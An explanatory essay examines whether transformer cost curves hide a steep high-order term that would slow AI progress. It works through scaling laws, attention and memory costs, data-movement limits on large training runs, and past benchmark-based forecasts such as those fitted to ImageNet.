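# Would a hidden high-order cost term in transformers keep AI progress slow?

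## What the hypothesis says and how a hidden cost term would show

The transformer is the kind of neural network behind most of today's leading AI systems, including the chatbots and coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Transformers improve as developers put more computing power into them, and much of the past decade's progress in AI has come from larger training runs. Each further gain has also tended to cost more than the last. One pessimistic view is that a transformer's cost includes a term that is too small to notice at the performance reached so far but grows so steeply with performance that it will eventually exceed almost any budget, after which progress could only be slow. The idea has no single author, but parts of it appear in essays on scaling and in forum arguments, such as one about the price of solving the ARC-AGI puzzles.

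### How developers make a transformer, and what they pay for

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a system for machine translation. Like any neural network, it passes data through layers of simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections, called weights, determine its output. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors. The transformer differs from other neural networks in its reliance on attention, a mechanism that helps the model focus on the most relevant parts of its input, such as the words most important to a sentence's meaning (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

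In pretraining, the first of two main stages of training, the model works through a very large body of text and code, split into words and pieces of words called tokens. At each point, it predicts the next token by giving every possible token a probability. Its average error, called the loss or log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on a token is about 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and zero if the model gave it a probability of one. No model can reach an average loss of zero, because text is partly unpredictable. The loss due to this unpredictability is called the irreducible loss, and the rest is the reducible loss.

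Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to success. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes this stage as eliciting abilities already latent in the model after pretraining. RL also teaches models to reason at length before answering, so each use takes more compute.

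Developers measure the computation used in training, or compute, by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives totals of about 4 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. By these figures, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used roughly 70 times as much compute as the model before.

### The cost-performance function

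In economics, the frontier cost of an output is the lowest price of getting at least a given amount of it, across all available producers and all the mixes of inputs they could use. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. When the output is performance, the frontier cost is the cost-performance function C(P), the least cost, in computing or in money, at which a transformer reaches performance P or better.

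The hypothesis is then that C(P) looks something like aPᵐ + bPⁿ, where n is much larger than m and b is tiny. (The second term could also grow faster than any power, as an exponential does.) Everything observed so far would come from the region where the first term dominates. The hypothesis also holds that gains per year must be small once the high-order term takes over. That doesn't follow from the shape of C(P) alone, as a worked example shows, so it needs a separate argument.

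Suppose that C(P) = P + 0.000001·P⁵.

| Performance P | First term | Second term | Total cost | Rise in cost for a 1% gain in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 1.04% |
| 20 | 20 | 3.2 | 23.2 | 1.6% |
| 31.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 63.2 | 3% |
| 62 | 62 | 916 | 978 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 5% |

At P = 10, the second term adds 1% to the cost. Training runs vary by more than that for ordinary reasons, so an analyst with data up to P = 10 would fit a straight line and see nothing wrong. The two terms are equal at a P of about 32, and at P = 100 the second is a hundred times the first. A developer who raises the budget a hundredfold, from 10.1 to 1,010, would expect P to reach about 1,000 based on the straight line, but it would reach only about 62. Another hundredfold increase would raise P only to about 159.

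A clean record is less reassuring the steeper the hidden term is, because steeper terms would do more damage and give less warning. Here the fifth-power term adds only 1% to the linear term when the budget is 10.1, but equals it by the time the budget is six times larger. A squared term that also added 1% at P = 10 would not equal the linear term until P = 1,000, when the budget would be about 200 times the original. A 20th-power term would do so before P = 13.

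The hidden term in this example sharply slows the growth of P, but that growth is still exponential. If spending grows tenfold every year, P grows tenfold a year while the first term dominates and about 1.6-fold a year once the second does. For P to grow slowly, either spending must stop growing that fast or the hidden term must grow faster than any power of P. If the term were exponential, tenfold yearly growth in spending would add only a fixed amount to P each year.

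### Steep, bending, capped

People who worry about diminishing returns may have any of three quite different curves in mind.

On a steep curve, cost grows as a high, constant power of performance, so each doubling of performance multiplies the cost by the same large factor. Such a curve has no hidden term. Any progress AI has made already reflects that factor, so a forecaster who knows the budgets can extend the line.

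The worked example is a bending curve. The resources needed for each doubling rise along the curve, so earlier doublings are a misleading guide to later ones. Of the three shapes, only this one counts as a hidden high-order term.

A capped cost curve has a level that no amount of spending can reach. For example, C(P) = P/(1 − P/50) gives a cost of 12.5 at P = 10 and 2,450 at P = 49, and has no finite value at P = 50.

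Public debate conflates these three curves. Late in 2024, Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* discussed the same news in terms of a "wall", "diminishing returns" and a report that pretraining results had "plateaued". The news was in part that an unreleased OpenAI model had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. One disappointing step of that kind is consistent with all three curves. A reader's notes on Ord's essay, *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, also summarise it as arguing that progress will soon hit a wall unless something new turns up, but the essay's own phrase, "poor but predictable scaling", describes a steep curve.

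There is a formula that holds all three shapes. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, write an error measure y as a function of the resource x, which may be compute, data or model size:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

The constant a is the limit that y approaches as x grows, so if a is above the lowest value the task allows, it caps performance below what is possible. The constant c₀ is the initial slope on a plot with logarithmic axes, and when it is small, each improvement in y takes a large increase in x. Each i labels a break, where the slope changes by cᵢ around the point dᵢ, and a larger fᵢ makes the change more gradual. With no breaks, the formula is an ordinary power law plus a constant.

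Their most useful result here is that a sharp enough break in the error curve can't be predicted from measurements taken before it, however good they are. They trained a very small transformer to add four-digit numbers, and its error changed course sharply at around 415 training examples. To predict the curve beyond that point, they needed data from runs with at least 720 examples. When they replaced the real runs with a noiseless simulation, they still needed points from 415 upwards. In the two-term example, by contrast, perfect measurements at low P would reveal the second term. This is a toy model on a toy task, but the reasoning is general, and it applies to improvements as well as slowdowns. In the addition task, the error began to fall *faster* after the break.

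### The order of the term depends on the scale

Whether a cost term is "high-order" depends on the scale used to measure performance. If we measure performance in the worked example by Q = P⁵ instead of P, the cost becomes Q^(1/5) + 0.000001·Q, and the fifth-power term becomes linear. If we use the logarithm of P, the same term becomes exponential. Neither change affects what the systems actually cost or how they rank, since any increasing function of P puts them in the same order.

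Scaling research has many real examples. In the early fitted laws that Ord's essay draws on, loss falls as roughly the 1/20th power of compute. The essay defines accuracy as one divided by loss, so compute rises as the 20th power of accuracy, but few people have a use for accuracy measured this way.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, work out how several more familiar scales hang together. Let the reducible loss per token be L, and let it fall with compute as L = A·C^(−α). If a question needs T correct tokens in a row, and errors strike independently, the chance of a right answer is e^(−LT). When LT is small the error rate ε is therefore about LT, and halving it means halving the loss. With a widely used set of fitted exponents, that takes about 90 times the training compute. Now look at the cost on three scales:

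- On benchmark accuracy the curve runs into 100%, and no budget buys more.
- On "nines" of reliability (90%, 99%, 99.9%) the cost is exponential: if halving the error takes a factor of 90, each further nine takes a factor of about three million.
- On task length the cost is a power. A task of n steps, each of which fails with probability ε, succeeds half the time when n is about 0.69/ε, so doubling the length also takes a factor of 90, which makes cost rise as roughly the 6.5th power of length.

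One underlying law has thus produced one result that looks like a cap, one that is exponential and one that is only steep. The benchmark's cap comes from how it is scored. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where any cheap phone now beats the world champion. Win rates against people can't rise any further, but the engines' strength ratings against each other may keep climbing.

The scoring scale can also produce sharp turns. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the dispute over "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly in larger models. Performance jumps when answers are scored as right or wrong, but it improves smoothly when the same models are scored by the probabilities they assign to the correct tokens.

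In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue for measuring progress by the length of task a model can complete. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one error ruins the task, the length it completes with success rate s is ln(s)/ln(p). Raising p from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a short test, but at s = 0.5 it increases the length from 69 steps to 693. To test this, they gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and had them keep a running total as the words came in, so that neither knowledge nor planning could be the obstacle. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but the larger ones kept going for many more turns. The formula treats p as constant, whereas models without explicit reasoning became less accurate per step as their own mistakes accumulated in the context. It still shows how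 the same improvement can look nearly flat when measured by per-step accuracy and steep when measured by task length.

But relabelling works only between scales that put systems in the same order, and loss and task length no longer do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports time horizons measured by the research group METR. A model's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the software tasks it completes half the time. It rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 3 hours for GPT-5. Yet pretraining loss barely differed between GPT-4 and the still later GPT-5.2, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Most of the gain in time horizon came from RL and longer reasoning, and OpenAI notes that reasoning raises capability without lowering the loss at all. A hidden term in the cost of lower loss would therefore not necessarily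 be a hidden term in the cost of longer tasks.

Economic value is the scale investors care about and the least understood. Forethought's essay allows that financial returns could rise quickly enough with technical quality to justify steep costs. A commenter in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* describes the opposite case. If people earn a constant hourly wage, a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, which justifies at most doubling the cost. The commenter finds this implausibly simple, and it probably is, since a week's work that solves an open research problem is worth more than a week of routine work. Nobody in the exchange had data on how value changes with capability.

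Relabelling the scale doesn't change the cost of a specific achievement. For example, the least cost at which a transformer proves a particular theorem is the same on every scale. If no budget would be enough, that is also true on every scale.

### Paying once, paying every time, and moving the curve

A developer pays for training once but pays for inference, which is running the finished model, at every use. If training costs F and each of N uses costs c, the full cost per use is F/N + c. A $1 billion training run spread over 100 billion answers adds one cent to each, and a $100 billion run adds a dollar. A large enough market can therefore make a high-order term in F small per use, but it can't do the same for one in c, because every use incurs c in full.

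Erol and colleagues measure the cost of use by dividing the price of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. An attempt that costs 10 cents and succeeds one time in five has a "cost-of-pass" of 50 cents. If the model never succeeds, the cost-of-pass is infinite, which corresponds to the capped curve. They also include a human expert among the options, which is sensible because a steep cost curve does little to hold back adoption if it stays below the expert's fee up to the desired performance.

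The other complication is that C(P) describes the methods of a given moment. Developers move along the curve by spending more, but a better method or a cheaper chip shifts the curve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimate that the compute needed for a set level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (uncertainty range 2 to 22 months). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites the example of nanochat, a small project that matches GPT-2 at one 600th of the training cost. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that with diminishing returns along the curve, progress continues only if such gains keep coming.

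How much better algorithms help depends on what they do to the hidden term. Forethought's essay cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that compute grew 4-fold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3 each year, so effective compute grew 12-fold a year. But the essay argues that the algorithms lower only the constant in front and leave the exponent unchanged. In the worked example, once the fifth-power term dominates, 12-fold growth raises P by about 64% a year, and the algorithms alone would raise it by 25%. A new method that removed the fifth-power term would raise P far more and immediately restore the straight line.

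A chart of the best model each year is therefore poor evidence about C(P), because better methods can hide a bend in C(P) and a pause in spending can make one seem to appear when there is none.

### What would count as evidence

Evidence for a steep curve would come from a set of models built by one method at many budgets and measured on a scale chosen in advance. On logarithmic axes, their costs should lie on a straight line with a high slope over several orders of magnitude. A low slope on a scale that people have reason to care about would be evidence against a steep curve.

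If the costs bend away from that line, the largest models will all cost more than the fit to the smaller ones predicts, and the gap will widen with size. One large run that does worse than predicted is weak evidence, because large runs can go wrong for ordinary reasons. The gap should persist after developers have retuned their methods for the larger scale. It would be better still to find the term directly, by identifying some part of the computation or hardware whose share of the cost grows with size. If the line stays straight far past the predicted turning point, that prediction is wrong, but a very steep term could still cause a bend just beyond the last data point. The hypothesis therefore has to state roughly where the bend comes.

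Caps are the easiest to refute, since one transformer above the proposed level is enough, however much compute it used. Supporting one is harder, because scores and loss can level off for other reasons. A score that levels off near 100% shows only that the test can't measure further improvement. A plateau in loss is ambiguous because nobody knows the irreducible loss of real text, and OpenAI expects smaller improvements in loss near that floor to correspond to larger leaps in ability. Better evidence for a cap would be a task that people or some other kind of machine can do, but that transformers keep failing at the same rate as the compute for both training and running them grows by several orders of magnitude.

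## Costs that grow faster than the model: attention and moving data

Taken literally, the hypothesis is an engineering claim that some part of the work inside a transformer grows faster than the rest. Some parts do, and engineers have formulas for them. Attention takes more work per token as the text gets longer, and a training run spread over more chips spends a larger share of its time moving data.

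### What attention costs

A transformer holds each token as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width, and updates the list in one layer after another. In each layer, attention has four steps:

1. The model multiplies the list by three square grids of weights, each d by d, to get a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like a label, and the value like the content behind the label.
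2. It scores every token in the context by multiplying that token's key by the query, number by number, and adding up the products.
3. It converts the scores into shares that add up to one.
4. It blends the values of all the tokens in those shares and multiplies the result by a fourth d-by-d grid.

A feed-forward network then works on each token separately, typically widening the list to 4d numbers and narrowing it again.

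The four attention grids contain 4d² weights and the feed-forward network 8d². Each of these 12d² weights takes one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 24d² operations. With n tokens in the context, scoring the keys takes another 2nd operations and blending the values 2nd more. The forward cost per token and layer is therefore:

24d² + 4nd

Training takes about three times as much compute as the forward pass alone, because working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly twice as much as the forward pass. The formula for training compute in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the same two terms, each multiplied by three.

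For the last token in a text of n tokens, attention takes as much compute as the rest of the layer when n = 6d, where d is the model's width. For a model as wide as GPT-3, with d = 12,288, that is about 74,000 tokens. At a million tokens, attention takes about 13.6 times as much compute as the rest of the layer. Earlier tokens need less attention compute because language models use causal masking, which hides later tokens, so a token halfway through has only n/2 keys to score. Averaged over the whole text, attention takes 2·n·d operations per token, which equals the rest of the layer at about 147,000 tokens and is 6.8 times as much at a million.

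Reading a text of n tokens thus takes 24d²n + 2dn² operations per layer. The second term starts small and eventually dominates, like the hidden term in the hypothesis, but it grows with context length rather than performance. It is only quadratic, and developers know its size in advance.

The attention term also shrinks relative to the other term as the model gets wider, because the ratio between them is n/6d. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) leaves attention out of its analysis of giant training runs because the texts used in most of training are short compared with the width of the feed-forward network. Attention takes the largest share of compute in small models that read long inputs. *Pixel-Resolved Long-Context Learning for Turbulence at Exascale* (2025), which trains transformers on fluid flows, estimates that a 5-million-parameter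 model reading a million tokens at a time takes about as much compute to train as a 1-billion-parameter model reading 57,000, given the same amount of data.

### The memory for keys and values

To generate each new token, a model needs the keys and values of all the earlier tokens, which the software stores in the KV cache. In a plain transformer, each token adds 2d numbers per layer to the cache, where d is the model's width. With GPT-3's width and 96 layers, at two bytes per number, that is 4.7 megabytes per token. A million tokens of context would take 4.7 terabytes for a single user, or the memory of about 60 Nvidia H100 chips.

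The cache grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but it often becomes a limit before the arithmetic does. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), memory capacity is usually the main limit when a model generates text, because each new token and each additional user enlarges the cache. The chip must also read the stored keys and values for every token it produces. *Every Attention Matters* (2025), from the developers of a long-context model, treats the amount of data read as a major factor in speed.

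### Cheaper attention

Sparse attention lets each query use only a fixed number of keys, so the blending step takes the same computation per query however long the text is. A small additional component, the indexer, chooses the keys. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes a version that merges the keys and values of neighbouring tokens and then selects among the merged entries. At a million tokens, its larger model, V4-Pro, needs 27% as many operations per token as the previous model, V3.2, and 10% as much cache.

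DeepSeek went further in September 2026. The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) shares cached entries between layers and stores them as 4-bit numbers. The part of its cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first model, so a million tokens fit in under a gigabyte. Lengthening the context 256-fold, from 4,000 tokens to a million, adds only a quarter to the operations per token written. (DeepSeek counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, so some of the saving comes from coarser arithmetic.)

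It is hard to isolate how much these changes reduce quality, because each new DeepSeek model also had new training data and other design changes. DeepSeek found only marginal degradation from the 4-bit cache, and V4.1-Flash performs better overall than V4-Flash. V4.1-Flash still trails the largest models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge, probably more because of its size than its attention.

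However, the indexer usually still scores every earlier key or block of keys, so the quadratic term remains, with a smaller coefficient. In *Latent Sparse Attention*, Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues (2026) timed one sparse layer of GLM-5.3-Flash on a 10-million-token text and found that the indexer took 98% of the reading time. Their method groups similar keys into clusters and arranges the clusters in a tree. For each query, the indexer searches only the promising branches, so its work for the whole text grows as n log n instead of n². They also tested the clustering method on Qwen-3.8-27B, a model with full attention. At 10 million tokens, one layer read the text 72 times as fast as before and wrote 42 times as fast, with similar accuracy.

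Selecting only the top few tokens works well when a few tokens matter a great deal, but it misses much of the relevant information when relevance is spread thinly over many. *Stratified Sparse Attention* (2026) adds a random sample of the remaining tokens, which narrows the gap to full attention at extreme sparsity but doesn't close it.

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary in each layer. Each layer updates its summary with every token, so the millionth token takes no more work to process than the first. But a fixed-size summary can't preserve every detail of an arbitrarily long text. *KVBuffer* (2026) reports that plain linear attention does worse than full attention at retrieving facts from long contexts and in general quality.

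Many recent models are therefore hybrids, which combine a few full-attention layers with a larger number of layers that need less computation. With r linear layers for each full one, the cache shrinks by roughly a factor of r, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025). Ring-2.5-1T has a ratio of seven to one and also compresses its cache, which together make the cache about 36 times smaller, according to *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026). The same paper finds that at 32,000 tokens, the hybrid MiMo-V2-Flash produces cache data at one-thirteenth the rate of MiniMax-M2.5. Hybrids keep most of the retrieval ability of full attention, but computation in their full-attention layers still grows quadratically with context length. If one layer in eight has full attention and attention in the others adds no computation, the context length at which attention takes as much computation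 as the rest of the model rises from 6d to 48d, or from 74,000 tokens to about 590,000 at GPT-3's width.

| Kind of attention | Work to read n tokens | Work to write one more | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | n² | n | n |
| Sparse, indexer scans all keys | n², small coefficient | n, small coefficient | n |
| Sparse, tree search | n log n | log n | n |
| Linear | n | fixed | fixed |
| Hybrid of full and linear | n², in a few layers | n, in a few layers | n, in a few layers |

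The attention term limits how much text a model can consult at once, and it may also limit performance. DeepSeek argues that quadratic attention fundamentally constrains models that improve by reasoning for longer. The argument has some merit, because long tasks fill long contexts. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that agents with long contexts now account for most of the traffic on production systems, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts a shortage of computing power for this kind of work.

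Even if developers keep full attention and the context has to grow in proportion to the length of the task, a task twice as long costs at most four times as much to run. That is a large increase for a company that pays it on every use, but it is far from enough to stop progress, and the increase is already much smaller for the systems in use. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold.

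### Cutting the weight term

Mixture-of-experts models reduce the other term, 24d². They divide each feed-forward network into many experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (the individual weights) but uses only 49 billion, about 3%, on any one token. V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion of its 552 billion parameters when generating text and 8 billion when processing input. DeepSeek found that, before the later stages of training, V4.1-Flash was comparable to V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third of the total parameters and a quarter of the active ones. Better training data contributed to that result, so it doesn't show that a model can leave most of its parameters unused on each token without losing capability.

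When the weights take less compute, attention overtakes them at a shorter context. The experts also sit on different chips, so tokens must travel to them and back in every layer. *X-MoE* (2025) reports that on Frontier, an American supercomputer, the time for this exchange stayed fairly stable from 32 to 256 chips and then rose sharply. The researchers suspected congestion between racks, which hold up to 256 chips each, and spread their experts across no more than 256 chips.

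### Why more chips move more data

Developers train a model in steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of tokens, work out how the weights should change, combine their results and update the model. The next step can start only after this update, and within a step, the computation for each layer can start only after the layer before it is finished.

A common rule of thumb is that training uses compute best at about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with ten times the parameters needs a hundred times the compute. Developers rarely train for more than six months, since hardware and methods go out of date, so most of the increase has to come from more and faster chips. With more chips, each one handles a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. Multiplying two square matrices with sides of length s takes about 2s³ operations but only 3s² reads and writes. Halving the side cuts the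 arithmetic by a factor of eight but the data movement by only four, so chips working on small pieces end up waiting for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that this starts on an H100 when the sides fall below about 900.

Some of this waste is already routine. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the communication overhead of one common method at 10–15% on 64 chips, and says that spreading a job carelessly across a 512-chip cluster can make it two to three times slower.

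### The 2024 forecast

In November 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated how large training runs could grow despite such losses. They assumed H100 chips, the methods of the time and a run of three months. Their best guess was that chips would begin to sit idle much more of the time at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, a size that runs would reach in about three years on the trend at the time. Past about 2 × 10³¹ operations, a run could not finish in three months.

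A high-order term does appear between those thresholds. When bandwidth (the rate at which data can move) is the bottleneck, the useful share of each chip's time might fall as the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, by their estimate. The number of chips then has to grow as the 3/2 or 4/3 power of the compute they deliver, so a run with ten times the compute would need about 32 or 22 times as many chips.

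The upper threshold is a cap set by latency, the minimum time a chip needs to finish even a tiny operation and pass on the result. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* calculates the cap from the number of training steps that fit in three months. A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, so with B tokens in a batch it takes 20N/B steps. Each step goes forward and backward through every layer, with two multiplications each way, and each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds. With 120 layers, a step therefore takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. About 1.8 billion such steps fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per batch, that is enough to train a model with about 400 trillion parameters, which takes about 2 × 10³¹ operations. More chips wouldn't help, because the steps have to happen in order.

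No known training run has been large enough to test the forecast. The largest that Epoch AI lists, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a fortieth of the lower threshold. Epoch estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year, and at that rate runs would reach the threshold in a little over two years. Growth hasn't been that regular, though. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5.

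### Larger batches and faster connections

The thresholds are most sensitive to the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer steps and more work to share out within each one, but beyond a critical batch size the extra tokens are mostly redundant. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that this critical size would grow as the cube root of the number of parameters. A study published days before theirs found that it grows faster, as the 0.47th power of the number of training tokens. When Epoch put that result into the simulation, the point at which chips begin to sit idle rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ operations.

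A run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations would use about 300 trillion tokens, and for that much data the formula allows batches of over 100 million tokens. This is a long extrapolation from a fit to a 302-million-parameter model, but later work supports the general pattern. *Power Lines* (2025) also found that the critical batch size grows as a power of the number of training tokens, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reports that the trade-off between batch size and steps depends on the amount of data and hardly on model size.

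Better optimizers, the rules that turn each batch into a change in the weights, also help. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon, a recent optimizer, needs fewer tokens than the standard AdamW to reach the same loss, and that this advantage doesn't shrink when batches exceed the critical size. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW even with larger batches. DeepSeek used Muon to train V4.

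Faster hardware does not affect the model's quality, but the hardware has to improve in two respects at once. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated several upgrades to an H100 cluster. In the table, NVLink is Nvidia's fast connection between chips, which joined only eight chips in their baseline.

| H100 cluster | Operations at which chips begin to sit idle |
|---|---|
| As sold in 2024 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
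| All delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speeds between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ |

Since then, Nvidia's newer racks have joined 72 chips by NVLink, and memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation of chips, but memory latency hasn't improved at all, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. The lower threshold has therefore probably moved up, but there is little reason to think the upper one has.

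Developers can also stop requiring all chips to work in step. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind method for training one model across distant data centers over slower connections. Such methods let groups of chips work separately and combine their results only occasionally, so training no longer follows the strict sequence that the latency calculation assumes. No published run near 10²⁸ operations shows how this affects model quality.

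### A limit on runs or on performance?

Under the formula, the latency cap grows with the square of the time allowed for a run, so allowing six months instead of three would raise it fourfold. Money would run out before a run reached the cap. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that a run of 10³⁰ operations, a twentieth of the cap, would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. Epoch AI has forecast that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations will probably be feasible by 2030, after considering power, chip production, data and latency.

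So the bend at the lower threshold is the part of the curve that matters in the next few years, unless larger batches and better networks remove it. Past the bend, the number of chips would rise as roughly the 9th or 10th power of task length, instead of the 6.5th power estimated earlier for compute. That would make an already expensive way of improving models noticeably more expensive, but only for developers who use a single three-month run and rely on pretraining for the whole gain.

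## Forecasts of a wall from benchmark accuracy: ImageNet, code and MMLU-Pro

The formulas for attention and data movement give the resources that a transformer of a given size needs, but not how accurate it will be. Several researchers have tried to estimate directly what a given accuracy would cost. They plot models' scores on a standard test, or benchmark, against the computing used to achieve them, fit a curve, and extend it to scores that no model has reached. Some of the resulting cost estimates exceed the output of the world economy. Three of these forecasts, made in 2020, 2023 and 2025, are old enough to compare with later scores.

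### Why error should be expensive to remove

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, began with a theoretical argument:

1. Neural networks benefit from having more weights than training examples, so the number of weights has to grow in proportion to the number of examples, n.
2. Training runs every example through every weight, so compute grows as n times n, or n².
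3. Estimates improve slowly with more data. In general, a model's root-mean-square error falls at best as 1/√n, so dividing the error by k takes k² times as many examples.

Halving the error takes four times the examples and four times the weights, so it takes 16 times the compute. If performance means one divided by error, compute grows at least as the fourth power of performance.

The argument also applies to language models. They have fewer weights than training tokens, but developers usually increase the two in proportion. The fourth power depends on how error is measured. Squared error falls as 1/n, so the same reasoning gives a second power. With either measure the power is constant, so the curve is steep but has no hidden term.

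Thompson and colleagues attribute deep learning's heavy use of computation to its flexibility. They simulated a problem with 1,000 possible inputs, of which only ten mattered. A model restricted to the right ten needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy, while a model that fitted all 1,000 inputs needed 1,500 observations, or 175 with a penalty that pushed useless weights towards zero. The penalty reduced the computation needed much less than it reduced the data. But if the designer of a restricted model leaves out an input that matters, the model stops improving early, however much data it gets.

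### The fit to ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. A model's score is the share of test images for which its first guess matches the label. Thompson and colleagues reviewed 1,058 papers on image and language tasks and recorded error rates and compute where reported. For ImageNet, compute rose as the ninth power of one over the error, so halving the error takes about 500 times the compute. The 95% range for the exponent was 7 to 13.9. Most image models of those years were convolutional networks, an older design, so the result is only indirect evidence about transformers.

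The ninth power refers to the operations in a single pass through the network. To estimate training compute, Thompson and colleagues multiplied the number of processors by their speed and running time, and got a power of about 14. Their price projections match this higher power. They projected that cutting the error rate from 11.5%, the best at the time, to 5% would take 100,000 times the compute, and that reaching 1% would take about 10³⁷ operations and cost $10²⁰, roughly a million times the world's annual output. The ninth power would have given a few quadrillion dollars, which is still many times the world's annual output.

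They also fitted a curve on which compute grows exponentially with one over the error. Such a term would make progress slow even if budgets grew exponentially, and on this curve 1% error would cost $10¹¹². The curve fitted the existing models about as well as the power law did, so the data could show that accuracy was expensive, but not which of the two curves the cost followed.

Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay these prices. They concluded that deep learning would miss such targets if current trends continued, and that researchers would have to find much more efficient methods.

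### Gwern's objection and the revised paper

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who follows scaling research, criticized the paper within a week. Other researchers had already scaled up individual designs in controlled experiments and measured the effect precisely. Gwern complained that Thompson and colleagues ignored nearly all of that work and instead took scattered data points from the wider literature.

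In July 2022 Thompson and colleagues released a revised version that covered 1,527 papers and included a comparison with 13 other studies. They now measured operations over the whole of training, and the ImageNet power rose to 12.5 (range 10.6 to 14.1), which means each halving of the error would take over 5,000 times the compute. The projected cost of reaching 1% error still fell to $10¹⁶, a ten-thousandth of the earlier figure, because the power estimated from hardware had dropped.

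| Test | Power in 2020 | Power in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, from operations | 9 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, from hardware and time | 14 | 10.8 |
| Finding objects in images | about 50 | 16 |
| Answering questions about a text | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Finding names in a text | about 50 | 37 |

These estimates changed too much in two years to support a price for reaching 1% error. The 2022 fits for question answering and for finding names also rest on only 12 models each. In a 2020 review, also titled *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, a reader had already noted that the trend for finding names came almost entirely from three outliers.

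Thompson and colleagues replied to the case for controlled experiments by arguing that such experiments can make a design look better than it is. If researchers tune a model at full size and then shrink it, the small versions may do badly because nobody tuned them, and the improvement with size will look impressive. Their example was NASNet, a family of image models whose compute grew as only the 5.3rd power of performance. Extending that curve to the compute of one of the largest vision models gives a predicted error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points better than the record, and no NASNet had come close to that error.

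This is a fair warning, but it doesn't justify fitting a trend across scattered papers. Gwern was right about that method, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit credits compute with some of the gains from methods. Better support for the estimate comes from one controlled comparison within EfficientNet, a family of models that stays near the record at every size. The compute it needed grew as the 12.3rd power of performance, almost the same as the 12.2 for the field on the same measure.

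### What the ImageNet labels allow

CoCa held the ImageNet record, with 9% error, when the revised paper appeared, and it still led the leaderboard in CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026). R&D World, citing the 2025 AI Index, reports 8.5% error (91.5% accuracy) in late 2024. Nobody has reached 5% error on the original labels.

The forecast appears to have been right, and even a little optimistic, but developers used the necessary compute for general language models instead of ImageNet classifiers. One version of the 2022 fit includes the year of each model to allow for better methods. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year, that version predicts that the error would have fallen from 9% in 2022 to about 5% in 2026. The revised paper estimates that 5% error requires about 10²⁶ operations, and xAI used roughly five times that for Grok 4.

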